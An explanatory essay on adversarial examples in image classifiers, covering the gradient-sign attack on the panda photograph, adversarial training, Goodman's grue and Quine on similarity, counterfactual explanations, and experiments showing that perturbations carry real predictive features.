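# Can a Model Tell an Adversarial Perturbation from a Real Feature That People Also See?

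## The panda, the gibbon and the question they raise

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and scores each category in a fixed list. Engineers train it on many labelled photographs, adjusting its internal numbers until the correct label usually gets the highest score. Such models match or beat people on some standard tests of naming objects, yet a change too faint for anyone to notice can give a different category the highest score. This change, an amount added to or subtracted from each pixel, is called a perturbation. Researchers call it adversarial when it is small, was found by optimisation, and makes the classifier give an answer that people judge wrong.

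The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The researchers gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. GoogLeNet labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a faint pattern that looks like coloured static when magnified, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person. Szegedy and other colleagues had already described the phenomenon, and the 2014 paper added a theory of why it happens and a way to produce it with little computation.

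People who retell the example often call the pattern noise. Whether that is accurate depends on what the pattern consists of, which depends on how the three researchers made it.

### How small the change was

An ordinary digital picture stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Of the several ways to measure how far a perturbation moves these numbers, two matter here. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a grey image has three pixels, each stored as one number, and these change by +2, −1 and +2, the ℓ∞ norm is 2 and the ℓ2 norm is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Changing only the middle pixel, by 3, gives the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm of 3. An ℓ∞ limit therefore allows a slight change everywhere at once, while an ℓ2 limit lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few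 places. The limit is called the budget and is written ε.

For the panda, ε was .007 in the ℓ∞ norm. GoogLeNet converts pixel levels from 0 to 255 into real numbers, and the paper describes .007 as the size of the smallest 8-bit step after that conversion. This fits a scale from −1 to 1, where one step is 2/255, or about .0078. If so, each value moved by roughly nine tenths of a step.

The change to the panda picture is too small to save in a standard 8-bit image file. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that it is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, which is the gap between adjacent levels in an 8-bit PNG. Saving the altered picture would round each value either back to the original or to a whole step away, so the file would not contain the image that GoogLeNet received. Goodfellow explains in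 *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the team altered the 32-bit numbers going into the network, and that the 8-bit picture they published did not change.

The 2014 paper argues from this that it is not rational for a classifier to respond differently to two inputs that differ by less than one level, because image files discard differences that small. This seems right about any single pixel, but it doesn't establish whether the pattern across all the pixels, at greater strength, appears in real photographs.

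### The gradient-sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues called their recipe the fast gradient sign method. It has four steps.

1. Compute the loss, J(θ, x, y), a number for how badly the model does on one image. Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers, x for the image and y for the correct label, "panda". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At 57.7% that is about 0.55.
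2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Training uses the gradient with respect to θ, to find out how to adjust the model. The attack holds θ fixed and works out, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and one backward pass through the network yields the gradient for all of them.
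3. Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1, and discard its size.
4. Multiply by ε and add the result to the image.

In symbols, the perturbation is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

After the attack "gibbon" had 99.3%, so at most 0.7% remained for "panda", and the loss had risen from 0.55 to at least 4.9.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a linear model to show why changes of less than one level can have such a large effect. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If there are n values and the weights have an average size of m, changing every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε·m·n. With n = 150,528, ε = .007 and weights of size .01 (an illustrative figure), the shift is about 10.5. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel out and typically leave a shift of about 0.03. GoogLeNet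 is not linear, but the paper argues that networks of its type behave almost linearly over short distances because their designers chose components that are easy to train.

The method used on the panda also works on many other images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a budget of .25 on a scale from 0 to 1 was enough to give a maxout network, one type of neural network, an error rate of 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Perturbations of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits without difficulty.

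An optimisation produced every sign in the pattern on the panda from the model's internal numbers, so the pattern is not random noise. That alone is little evidence of whether the pattern has anything to do with gibbons.

### Away from "panda", not towards "gibbon"

Attacks can be targeted or untargeted. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, illustrate the difference with a picture of a vase. A targeted attack makes the model classify the vase as a particular other thing, such as a cat, while an untargeted attack makes the model classify it as anything except a vase. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, gives formulas for both, which differ in a sign and a label. The untargeted attack adds ε times the sign of the loss gradient for the correct label, which raises the loss on that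 label. The targeted attack uses the attacker's chosen label instead and subtracts the term, which lowers the loss on the chosen label.

The formula in the 2014 paper uses the correct label and a plus sign, so the attack was untargeted. A University of Washington lecture describes the aim as misclassification to "anything but Panda". Popular accounts have been less clear about this. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, describes the perturbation as "calculated to make the image be recognized as a gibbon", which reads like a targeted attack.

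The formula used the label "panda" and did not target "gibbon", so the result is poor evidence that the pattern contains a gibbon's features. It is not evidence that the pattern lacks them either, because moving away from one category means moving towards others. For the usual loss, the gradient is a sum over all the rival categories. Each rival contributes the direction that raises its score relative to "panda", weighted by the probability the model already gives it. If the model already gave "gibbon" an appreciable probability, that category contributed to the perturbation, mixed with the contributions of hundreds of others.

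In the paper's figure, GoogLeNet classified the magnified pattern alone as "nematode", a kind of worm, with low confidence. A picture made of gibbon features might have scored higher for "gibbon", but the test is weak because the pattern looks like static, which resembles nothing in the training photographs. According to Elsayed and colleagues, people who look at the magnified perturbation recognise no meaningful structure. Even a targeted attack would not have shown whether the pattern contains gibbon features that people also see. It would have shown only that the pattern raises this model's score for "gibbon", which could happen with or without such features.

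### Transfer

A perturbation made for one network often fools others, which would not be expected if it exploited a quirk of that one network. Transfer is the effect of a perturbation made for one model on another model, or on people, and Goodfellow and colleagues measured it between models. They made adversarial digits against their maxout network and gave them to a much simpler linear classifier. Where both models erred, the linear one gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, although there were nine wrong digits it could have given. Averaging twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, did not remove the effect. The group still misclassified 87.9% of examples made to fool only one member.

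"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposes that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a perturbation that fools one also fools the others. That counts heavily against the idea that these perturbations exploit quirks of individual models. But the weights could be similar because the models learned something real in the images or because they share a flaw, and agreement among models is not enough to determine which.

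### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from worst-case perturbed images that keep their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and perturbed digits equal weight in training, and the error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same strength instead, the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%.

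Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the procedure as a single formula, now standard:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part of the formula is the largest loss L that any perturbation δ in S can cause, where S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε. E averages this worst loss over images x and their labels y, and the outer part adjusts θ to make the average small. The inner problem can't be solved exactly, so in practice the trainer approximates the solution by taking many small gradient-sign steps, returning the image to the allowed range after any step that leaves it. The attack on the panda corresponds to one such step. A classifier trained this way is called a robust model, and one trained in the ordinary way is called a standard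 model.

The defence partly works. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong robust models for ImageNet. They classify 71% to 80% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 42% to 62% under a standard set of attacks with a budget of 4/255. That budget lets each value change by up to four levels, more than four times the panda's budget. Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Communications of the ACM in *When Images Fool AI Models* that progress had flattened, with no significant breakthrough in five years.

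The label y in the formula stays the same whatever δ is. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that a rule that copies labels from nearby points takes the place of a human labeller. The rule is sound as long as no perturbation in S changes what the picture shows. The formula doesn't check this, so whoever chose S is assuming it. Elsayed and colleagues explicitly assume that small perturbations do not change the true class, and they count an altered image as misclassified if the answer differs from the label people gave the clean one. As the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out, a program can search for inputs with a high loss, but only people can say whether such an input still looks normal.

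### Three questions that are easy to run together

Photographs of real gibbons also contain fine patterns. Fur appears as slight differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and a classifier that ignored them all would lose information about the animal. A small change can therefore be meaningful. The model learns only from pixels and labels, and the labels don't specify which category people had in mind. Later experiments showed that some adversarial perturbations predict the labels of real photographs.

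To ask whether a pattern is "noise" or "a real feature" is to ask several things at once:

- Did someone put the pattern there? This concerns the history of the image, and it is what a security engineer wants to know.
- Does the pattern predict the category in natural images? This is a matter of statistics, and the evidence has to come from photographs that nobody altered.
- Do people see the pattern as a sign of the category? This is a matter of human perception, and finding out means asking people.

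Suppose an attacker paints a small but recognisable gibbon's face into the panda photograph. The picture is the product of an attack, but such faces predict gibbons in natural photographs, and people see them as a sign of a gibbon. A classifier that answers "gibbon" has been tricked, even though it recognised the face correctly. Real attacks sometimes come close to this. Elsayed and colleagues mention a cat picture altered so that models would classify it as a computer from many angles. The altered picture developed features that look computer-like to people. They also mention an adversarial patch for "toaster" that looks rather like a toaster.

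The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose most of the gibbon pictures in a collection came from one camera whose sensor leaves a faint grid. Nobody added the grid to deceive anyone, and it predicts "gibbon" well within that collection. Yet people don't notice it, and wouldn't accept it as a sign of a gibbon if they did. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* calls a fine pattern like this "fair game" for a model that is scored only on matching the labels.

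Someone added the pattern to the panda photograph, and people do not see a gibbon in it. It is harder to say whether the pattern predicts anything in natural photographs, and looking at it does not help. An example in the 2014 paper shows why. A linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s has an error rate of only 1.6%, so its weights must contain real information about the two digits. The most damaging perturbation against this model consists of the signs of those weights, and it raises the error rate to 99%. Yet a person would not readily connect the perturbation with 3s or 7s. Taking the signs also discards the sizes of the weights, so the perturbation changes pixels that hardly matter as much as those that matter most. Only a test on unaltered digits could show how much of the information about the digits survives in the perturbation.

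## Why training data do not settle which categories people mean

Suppose a test on unaltered photographs showed that a faint pattern predicts the label "gibbon". A classifier that gave weight to the pattern would be using its training data well, but if someone added the pattern to a photograph of a panda and the classifier answered "gibbon", people would still call the answer wrong. Both judgements can be right, because people who use the word "gibbon" take much for granted that training data do not specify. The argument for this has four premises.

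1. The labels fix the right answer only for the training images.
2. Many different rules give the right answer on all of those images.
3. Some of these rules disagree with one another on perturbed images.
4. Nothing in the labels favours the rule that people use.

If all four hold, a model that has only the labels cannot determine whether a small pattern is noise or a sign of the category. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several incompatible conclusions and gives no reason to prefer one.

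### The labels and the rules that fit them

The first premise is hard to dispute, because a label only pairs one image with one category. A person knows much more about gibbons, but an ordinary classifier receives the word "gibbon" only as a position in a list of categories. Engineers often give a photograph's label to altered copies that nobody labelled, such as mirror images or the perturbed images used in adversarial training. Doing so relies on what they know about pandas and gibbons, so it adds information that the labels do not contain.

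An old story about tanks illustrates the second premise. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman retell it in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* and call it apocryphal. In the story, a vision system learns from photographs of forests with tanks, all taken on sunny days, and forests without tanks, all taken on overcast days. "Contains a tank" and "sunny" fit those labels equally well.

Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems should extend concepts beyond their training data, gives a cleaner example in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Each image shows one handwritten digit above another. In the training set, either both digits are 0s and the label is "zero", or both are 1s and the label is "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. Armstrong points out that the images contain hundreds, because the upper left curve of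 a 0, the upper right curve, or almost any other piece is enough to classify the image.

Even with just two features the labels leave a choice. They cover 0 over 0 and 1 over 1, and a rule also has to give some answer for the two mixed images. Four rules fit:

| Rule | 0 over 1 | 1 over 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the top digit | zero | one |
| Go by the bottom digit | one | zero |
| "One" if either digit is a 1 | one | one |
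| "One" only if both digits are 1s | zero | zero |

If k features always agree in training, the labels cover only two of the 2^k possible combinations. Each of the others could take either label, so 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit the training data. Three features give 64 rules. Ten features, say five pieces for each digit, give 2^1022, a number with 308 digits. More training images of the same sort would not reduce the number of rules that fit, since they would only repeat the two labeled combinations.

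The third premise needs its own evidence, because rules that fit the same labels might differ only on images that nobody will ever see. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which the correct category of every point is known. The two categories were points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, a network made no errors on 10 million samples. Yet the learned boundary was an ellipsoid, and along most of its axes it lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so some points on each sphere fell on the wrong side. Random sampling almost never produces such points, because a random point in many dimensions spreads its length over all the axes and the errors along different axes cancel out. An optimiser can find them by searching directly for points where the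 errors do not cancel.

Trained models learn rules that vary much less than the count of 2^1022 might suggest. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when two quite different models both misclassified an adversarial digit, they usually gave the same wrong answer. The labels still don't settle which categories people mean if the rule the models share differs from the one people use.

### Simplicity and built-in preferences

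Taken literally, the fourth premise is true, since two rules that fit every label have the same accuracy on the training set. But no learner works from labels alone. The training procedure makes some rules easier to reach than others, and the network's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) makes some easier to express. If these biases happened to match people's, a model could learn the intended rule even though the labels did not single it out.

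A preference for simple rules would remove most of the 2^1022, but it would not decide between the top digit and the bottom digit, which are equally simple. In the tank story it would favour the wrong rule, because measuring a photograph's brightness takes one sum over the pixels and recognising a tank takes far more computation. The spheres show that whatever training prefers is not quite simplicity as people judge it. The simple rule there is to compare a point's distance from the centre with some number between 1 and 1.3. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* remarks that a person would not need a million points to think of this rule, yet the network had not found it after a million.

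Armstrong makes a more hopeful point about a system that learns its goal from videos of happy people. The rule that fits best is "videos of happy people", but the intended rule, "people who are actually happy", comes much closer to fitting than a rule about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong strongly believes this but has not proved it. If it is right, a preference for simple, well-fitting rules would put the intended rule on a shortlist, though not necessarily at the top.

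Designers can also build the preference in. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, suggested something like this in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987). He thought that AI should avoid the philosophical problem of similarity instead of solving it, and should start out, as a baby does, with prejudices about which similarities matter. This may well be good engineering, but it concedes the fourth premise, because the designer supplies what the labels lack.

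### What unlabelled images add

A model could use unlabelled images as well as labelled ones. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong explains that unlabelled images can show which features can occur without each other. If a collection contains many images of 0 over 1 and 1 over 0, the distinction that matters is between the top digit and the bottom digit. If it instead contains digits whose left half comes from a 0 and whose right half comes from a 1, other features matter.

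Unlabelled images can greatly reduce the number of rules to choose between. In the version with ten pieces, suppose these images show that whole digits can vary separately, but the pieces of a single digit always change together. Only four combinations then occur. On the images in the collection, each of the 2^1022 rules therefore matches one of the four in the table, and nobody has had to label another image.

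Someone still has to choose among the four. In Armstrong's second example, smiling faces carry the word "happy" and unsmiling faces the word "sad". Once a system is shown smiling faces labelled "sad" in the picture itself, it can infer two candidate rules, one about expressions and one about text. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, says it isn't obvious which one the designers want. Armstrong agrees, and adds that even counting two candidates depends on a human judgement about which features are important. The benchmark built from these pictures therefore tests a method on both rules without requiring it to pick one.

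Attackers can combine features in ways that do not occur in the training data. Ordinary photographs may never pair the shape of a panda with a fine pattern that predicts "gibbon", but an attack creates that pairing on purpose. If engineers added such images to the training data without labels, a model could learn that a shape can appear without its usual pattern. It would still have no evidence about whether people apply the word "gibbon" according to the shape or the pattern.

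### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same gap in ordinary scientific reasoning. He called an object "grue" if someone observes it before some future date t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two hypotheses predict different colours for every emerald first examined after t. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is the problem of explaining why the evidence supports only the first hypothesis.

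Which hypothesis counts as simple depends on the vocabulary, so an appeal to simplicity is a weak objection to the fourth premise. Goodman answered the complaint that "grue" is a contrived word with a date hidden in it by defining "bleen" as blue if observed before t and green otherwise. "Green" then means "grue if observed before t, and bleen otherwise", so it would be the contrived word for someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words. A classifier's vocabulary consists of pixel values and weights. A linear model of a colour photograph with 150,528 values needs 150,528 weights whether the weights form a neat stripe or something that looks like static.

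Goodman concluded that people favour "green" only because it is entrenched, meaning that they have long used it to make predictions, but few readers have found this explanation reassuring.

Filan put a modern version of the riddle to Armstrong. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps getting longer. Someone who appears to want a high bank balance might instead want a high balance until the chain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Everything the person has done so far fits both descriptions. Armstrong proposed ignoring "grue and bleen" cases unless there is some hint of a reversal, as people already do with empirical questions. A preference that was going to flip should leave traces in what the person says or does.

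This policy is sensible, and scientists could hardly work without it. But it depends on knowing which changes are relevant, and Armstrong concedes that people use human judgement for that. It also doesn't help a classifier resist perturbations. If a fine pattern predicted "gibbon" throughout training, then a change in that pattern is evidence, and a policy of following the evidence would favour switching the label to "gibbon" when the pattern changes.

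### What evolution justifies

W. V. Quine, another American philosopher, offered a better reason than habit for trusting "green". In a passage from "Natural Kinds" reproduced in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine treats the human sense of similarity as part of our animal inheritance and, insofar as it makes predictions succeed, as presumably a product of natural selection. On this account, green things look alike to people because grouping them together helped their ancestors, while grouping grue things would not have helped.

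Natural selection gives people some reason to trust their sense of similarity in conditions like those it evolved in. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, calls this support "defeasible", meaning that further evidence can overturn it. That description seems right. Natural selection also helps explain why annotators who have never met agree about most photographs, since they inherited much the same sense of similarity.

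Natural selection gives no reason to think that the features people overlook are unreal or useless, since it shaped human vision in one lineage of primates with one kind of eye. Buckner gives the example of tetrachromats, the many animals and few humans who have four kinds of colour-detecting cell and can tell apart colours that look the same to everyone else. Quine also recognised the limits of human perception, calling colour "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles", a remark that opens *Simple Colours* (2009). McCarthy doubted that colour is king even in our innate quality space, because children learn colour words late despite their parents' efforts. So anyone who wants to build the human sense of similarity into a machine first has to find out what it is.

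Quine also expected science to outgrow the inherited sense of similarity. In the passage that *Evolution Quotes* reproduces, the mature standard of similarity is whether one thing could replace another in the workings of nature as science describes them. Buckner applies this point to non-robust features, which are measurable properties of images that correlate with the correct label, but whose correlation a perturbation within the budget can destroy or reverse. Buckner reasons that attacks by definition change the machine's answer but not people's, so the features that attacks exploit are not natural in Quine's sense. Quine's argument does not show that such features are bad for prediction. Evolution gave people one starting point for inquiry, and neural networks may have found another. Buckner adds that some of the features may instead be artefacts, patterns that the model's own processing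 helps to create.

A "non-robust" feature is not necessarily "unnatural". The preprint treats "non-robust" as jargon for "incomprehensible to humans", but the definition refers to a perturbation budget and does not mention people. Faint stripes in an animal's fur could be visible to people and still be easy to erase within that budget.

Unlike grue, the features behind at least some perturbations continue to predict correctly in new cases. Nobody expects "all emeralds are grue" to hold up after t. But in *Discussion and Author Responses*, an exchange about experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, the experimenters reply to critics that models can learn from the perturbations alone and then classify new, unmodified images. The problem for image classifiers is harder than Goodman's in this respect, because we can't dismiss such features by waiting for their predictions to fail, as we can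 with grue.

Buckner's case is most persuasive where the right answer does not depend on people. In its first entry to the main protein-folding competition, AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that it may have relied on patterns too complex for people to grasp. If so, that is no objection to its predictions, because they can be checked against the proteins' measured shapes.

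Not all image categories are natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) calls a kind natural if the grouping follows how nature itself is organised and does not depend on what people do or care about. Gibbons plausibly qualify, but toasters do not, because people decide what counts as a toaster. Even a complete theory of natural kinds would leave that decision to them.

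### The same search, with and without an error

The search that produces adversarial examples can also be used to explain a model's decisions. When a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives the closest alternative input that would have produced a different result. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives a case in which the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. The paper also describes an adversarial example, in which an applicant gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she owns.

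One formula covers both:

x* = argmin over x′ of [ d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y_des) ]

x is the original input and x′ is a candidate replacement. The first term, d(x, x′), measures how much has changed. The second measures how far the model's answer, f(x′), is from the desired answer, y_des, and λ sets the weight of this second term. The search is for the x′ that minimizes the total.

When Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for machine learning in 2017, they called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Kieran Browne and Ben Swift later argued that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in whether the inputs mean anything to people, as salaries do and single pixel values do not. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and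 colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent. It also derives upper bounds on how far apart the methods' solutions can be and checks those bounds on real data sets.

Freiesleben accepts that counterfactuals and adversarial examples share the same mathematics but argues that they are different things. Suppose a classifier gave the correct answer for every image that has one. The search would still find counterfactuals for it. Starting from a handwritten 3, for example, it might find a similar-looking 9, which the classifier would correctly label 9. But the search would find no adversarial examples, because this classifier never mislabels an image. If counterfactuals can exist without adversarial examples, the two can't be the same thing.

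Freiesleben's definitions show where they part.

- A counterfactual to x is the nearest input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An adversarial example to x is an input x′ that lies within a distance ε of x, has f(x′) ≠ f(x), and is misclassified, so that f(x′) ≠ y_true(x′).

The definitions also differ on distance, since a counterfactual has to be the nearest such input and an attack only has to be near enough. Freiesleben regards this difference as minor. The term that matters is y_true(x′), the true label of the altered input, because it is the only part of either definition that a program with access to the model can't compute. Adversarial training has to use the label of the original image instead.

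According to Freiesleben, the search often produces errors with photographs because the training photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those from different categories lie far apart. A search for a different answer close to the original photograph will therefore probably land somewhere the training data do not cover, where the model's answers are unreliable. Loan applications, for which the search often produces useful advice, have few variables with simpler connections between them, and the search methods usually change only one or two. A distance measure closer to human judgement might reduce the errors with photographs, but Freiesleben leaves that as an empirical question.

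The loan example also shows that an applicant can deceive the bank without causing the software to make an error. An applicant who invents a €5,000 raise submits the same form as an honest applicant who earns the stated amount. By Freiesleben's definition, the software classifies the form correctly, so the form is not an adversarial example.

### What counts as the true category

The answer depends on what y_true means, and people who write about adversarial examples use it in several ways. It could be the category of the object in front of the camera, the label an annotator gave, the answer most people would give at a glance, or the answer an expert would give after studying the image at length.

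The object can't serve as a general standard for a classifier, even though it seems the most solid of these. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes, large enough changes to the pixels can turn any image into any other. Someone could edit a photograph of a cat until the file was identical to a photograph of a dog. If the photographed object determines the correct label, that label is "cat" for the edited file and "dog" for the original dog photograph. The classifier receives the same pixels both times, so it must get at least one case wrong.

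In any case, researchers do not always choose the correct label by what the object actually is. In one of the best-known attacks, which Freiesleben mentions, a classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle a rifle. The object was a piece of plastic, but researchers treat "turtle" as the correct label because that is what it looks like to people.

The annotator's label has the advantage of being available to the training procedure. But if that label defines the correct category, every mistake the annotator makes counts as correct, and perturbed images have no correct category unless someone labels them too.

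The remaining standard is people's judgement of the image as it stands, which can depend on how long they have to look. Elsayed and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat so that, according to Buckner, people with limited time often call it a dog. Both the object and the original label were "cat", so a classifier that answers "dog" is wrong by those standards, but its answer matches that of many people who saw the picture briefly. Buckner adds that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as though it is one, a distinction that may explain some of these answers. People with time to think can make that distinction, but ordinary training gives a classifier one list of categories and no way to mark the difference.

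Freiesleben describes the true label as the objectively correct one but relies in practice on expert inspection, and experts can be wrong. Freiesleben also accepts that some inputs have no true label, either because experts cannot agree on one or because the input is too unrealistic. If careful viewers were split over the altered cat, y_true would be undefined for that picture, and the answer "dog" would be neither correct nor an error.

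## Perturbations that carry real predictive signal

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether adversarial perturbations predict anything in unaltered photographs. The MIT group trained a new classifier on perturbed photographs whose labels all looked wrong to people, so that little besides the perturbations connected a picture with its label. The classifier still learned to label many ordinary photographs correctly. The group concluded that standard attacks work at least partly by changing features that predict the category.

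### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The paper defines its terms for a task with two categories, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data.

- A feature is useful if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ greater than 0.
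- A useful feature is robust if E[ inf over δ ∈ Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ greater than 0.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above 0, and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

E is an average over images and their labels. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points to the correct label and negative when it points to the other one. For a useful feature, this product is positive on average. Δ(x) is the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and "inf" is the lowest value of the product that an attacker can force with any of them. For a robust feature, the average stays positive even when the attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to every image.

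In *Malevolent Machine Learning* (Communications of the ACM), Ilyas cites a floppy ear as a robust feature because it still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels. For a non-robust feature, he suggests imagining a very faint pattern that reveals the true category.

In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and uses the sign to choose a class. Ordinary training sets the weights to fit the labels, so it gives weight to useful features whether or not they are robust.

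### A pattern too faint to see in any one pixel

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which every quantity can be calculated exactly. In a version with 10,000 pixels, each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 0.03 in one category and −0.03 in the other.

The sign of a single pixel matches the label 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance. The average of all 10,000 pixels has the same mean as a single pixel, 0.03 · y, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

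If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.06 against the label, which is 6% of a pixel's ordinary variation, the mean becomes −0.03 · y and the same rule is right only 0.13% of the time. Changes of the same size in random directions would typically move the mean by only 0.0006 and leave the rule as accurate as before.

By the definitions above, the average is a useful, non-robust feature. Once scaled to a variance of 1, it has a correlation of about 0.95 with the label, which the attack changes to −0.95.

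The pattern is real, but nobody could see it in a single pixel. A viewer might notice that pictures in one category are very slightly brighter overall, but changing the mean from 0.03 · y to −0.03 · y in a random half of the pixels removes that clue. Both categories are then equally bright on average, and the pattern looks like static. The arithmetic stays the same for a classifier that knows which pixels to add and which to subtract.

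In this example, attacked images from one category have exactly the same statistical distribution as unaltered images from the other. Only an image's history distinguishes the two, so no method of inspecting the pixels could tell them apart, and better engineering of the classifier would not help.

Tsipras and colleagues also include one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. A small attack can't change this feature's sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. To do better on ordinary images, a classifier has to use the faint features. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's error rate on ordinary images is at most δ, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary images is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack.

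It is less clear that real photographs force the same choice. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar artificial task in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces one that is accurate and not robust.

Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on how the experimenter measures distance. In the task with 10,000 pixels, the two categories' averages differ by 0.06. That difference is tiny by the measure that limits the attacker, but large compared with the 0.01 by which the average normally varies. Ilyas and colleagues study this mismatch in a task with two categories of normally distributed data. They prove that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker can do the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction. They call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon because people choose the measure that determines which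 changes count as small.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Nobody knows the useful features of real photographs in advance, so the MIT group used a trained classifier to find them. Their main experiment had five steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs. The group used a ResNet-50, a common type of network, and two collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".
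2. Choose a target category for each training picture. In one version the target is random. In the other a fixed rule moves every category on to the next one in the list, so that all frogs, for example, become horses.
3. Perturb the picture, within a small budget, until the classifier gives the target category. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the picture, that comes to about two of the 255 steps between black and white.
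4. Label the perturbed picture with its target. To a person, a picture labelled "horse" may now show an obvious frog.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone, and test it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
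| Perturbed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On restricted ImageNet, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if each of the 203 original categories contributes equally to the test, because 118 of them are dog breeds. But a classifier trained on either relabelled set would not learn to do that, because random targets make all nine labels about equally common, and the fixed rule gives the dog pictures another category's label.

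In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues explain why the experiment rules out the possibility that all the perturbations exploit quirks that predict nothing in natural images. A classifier might rely on such a quirk because it fitted accidents of its training set. An attacker could exploit the quirk, and a second classifier could learn it from the attacked pictures, but the second classifier would then fail on new photographs, where the quirk doesn't help predict the label. The second classifier did much better than chance on new photographs, so at least some of the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in untouched photographs of the target category.

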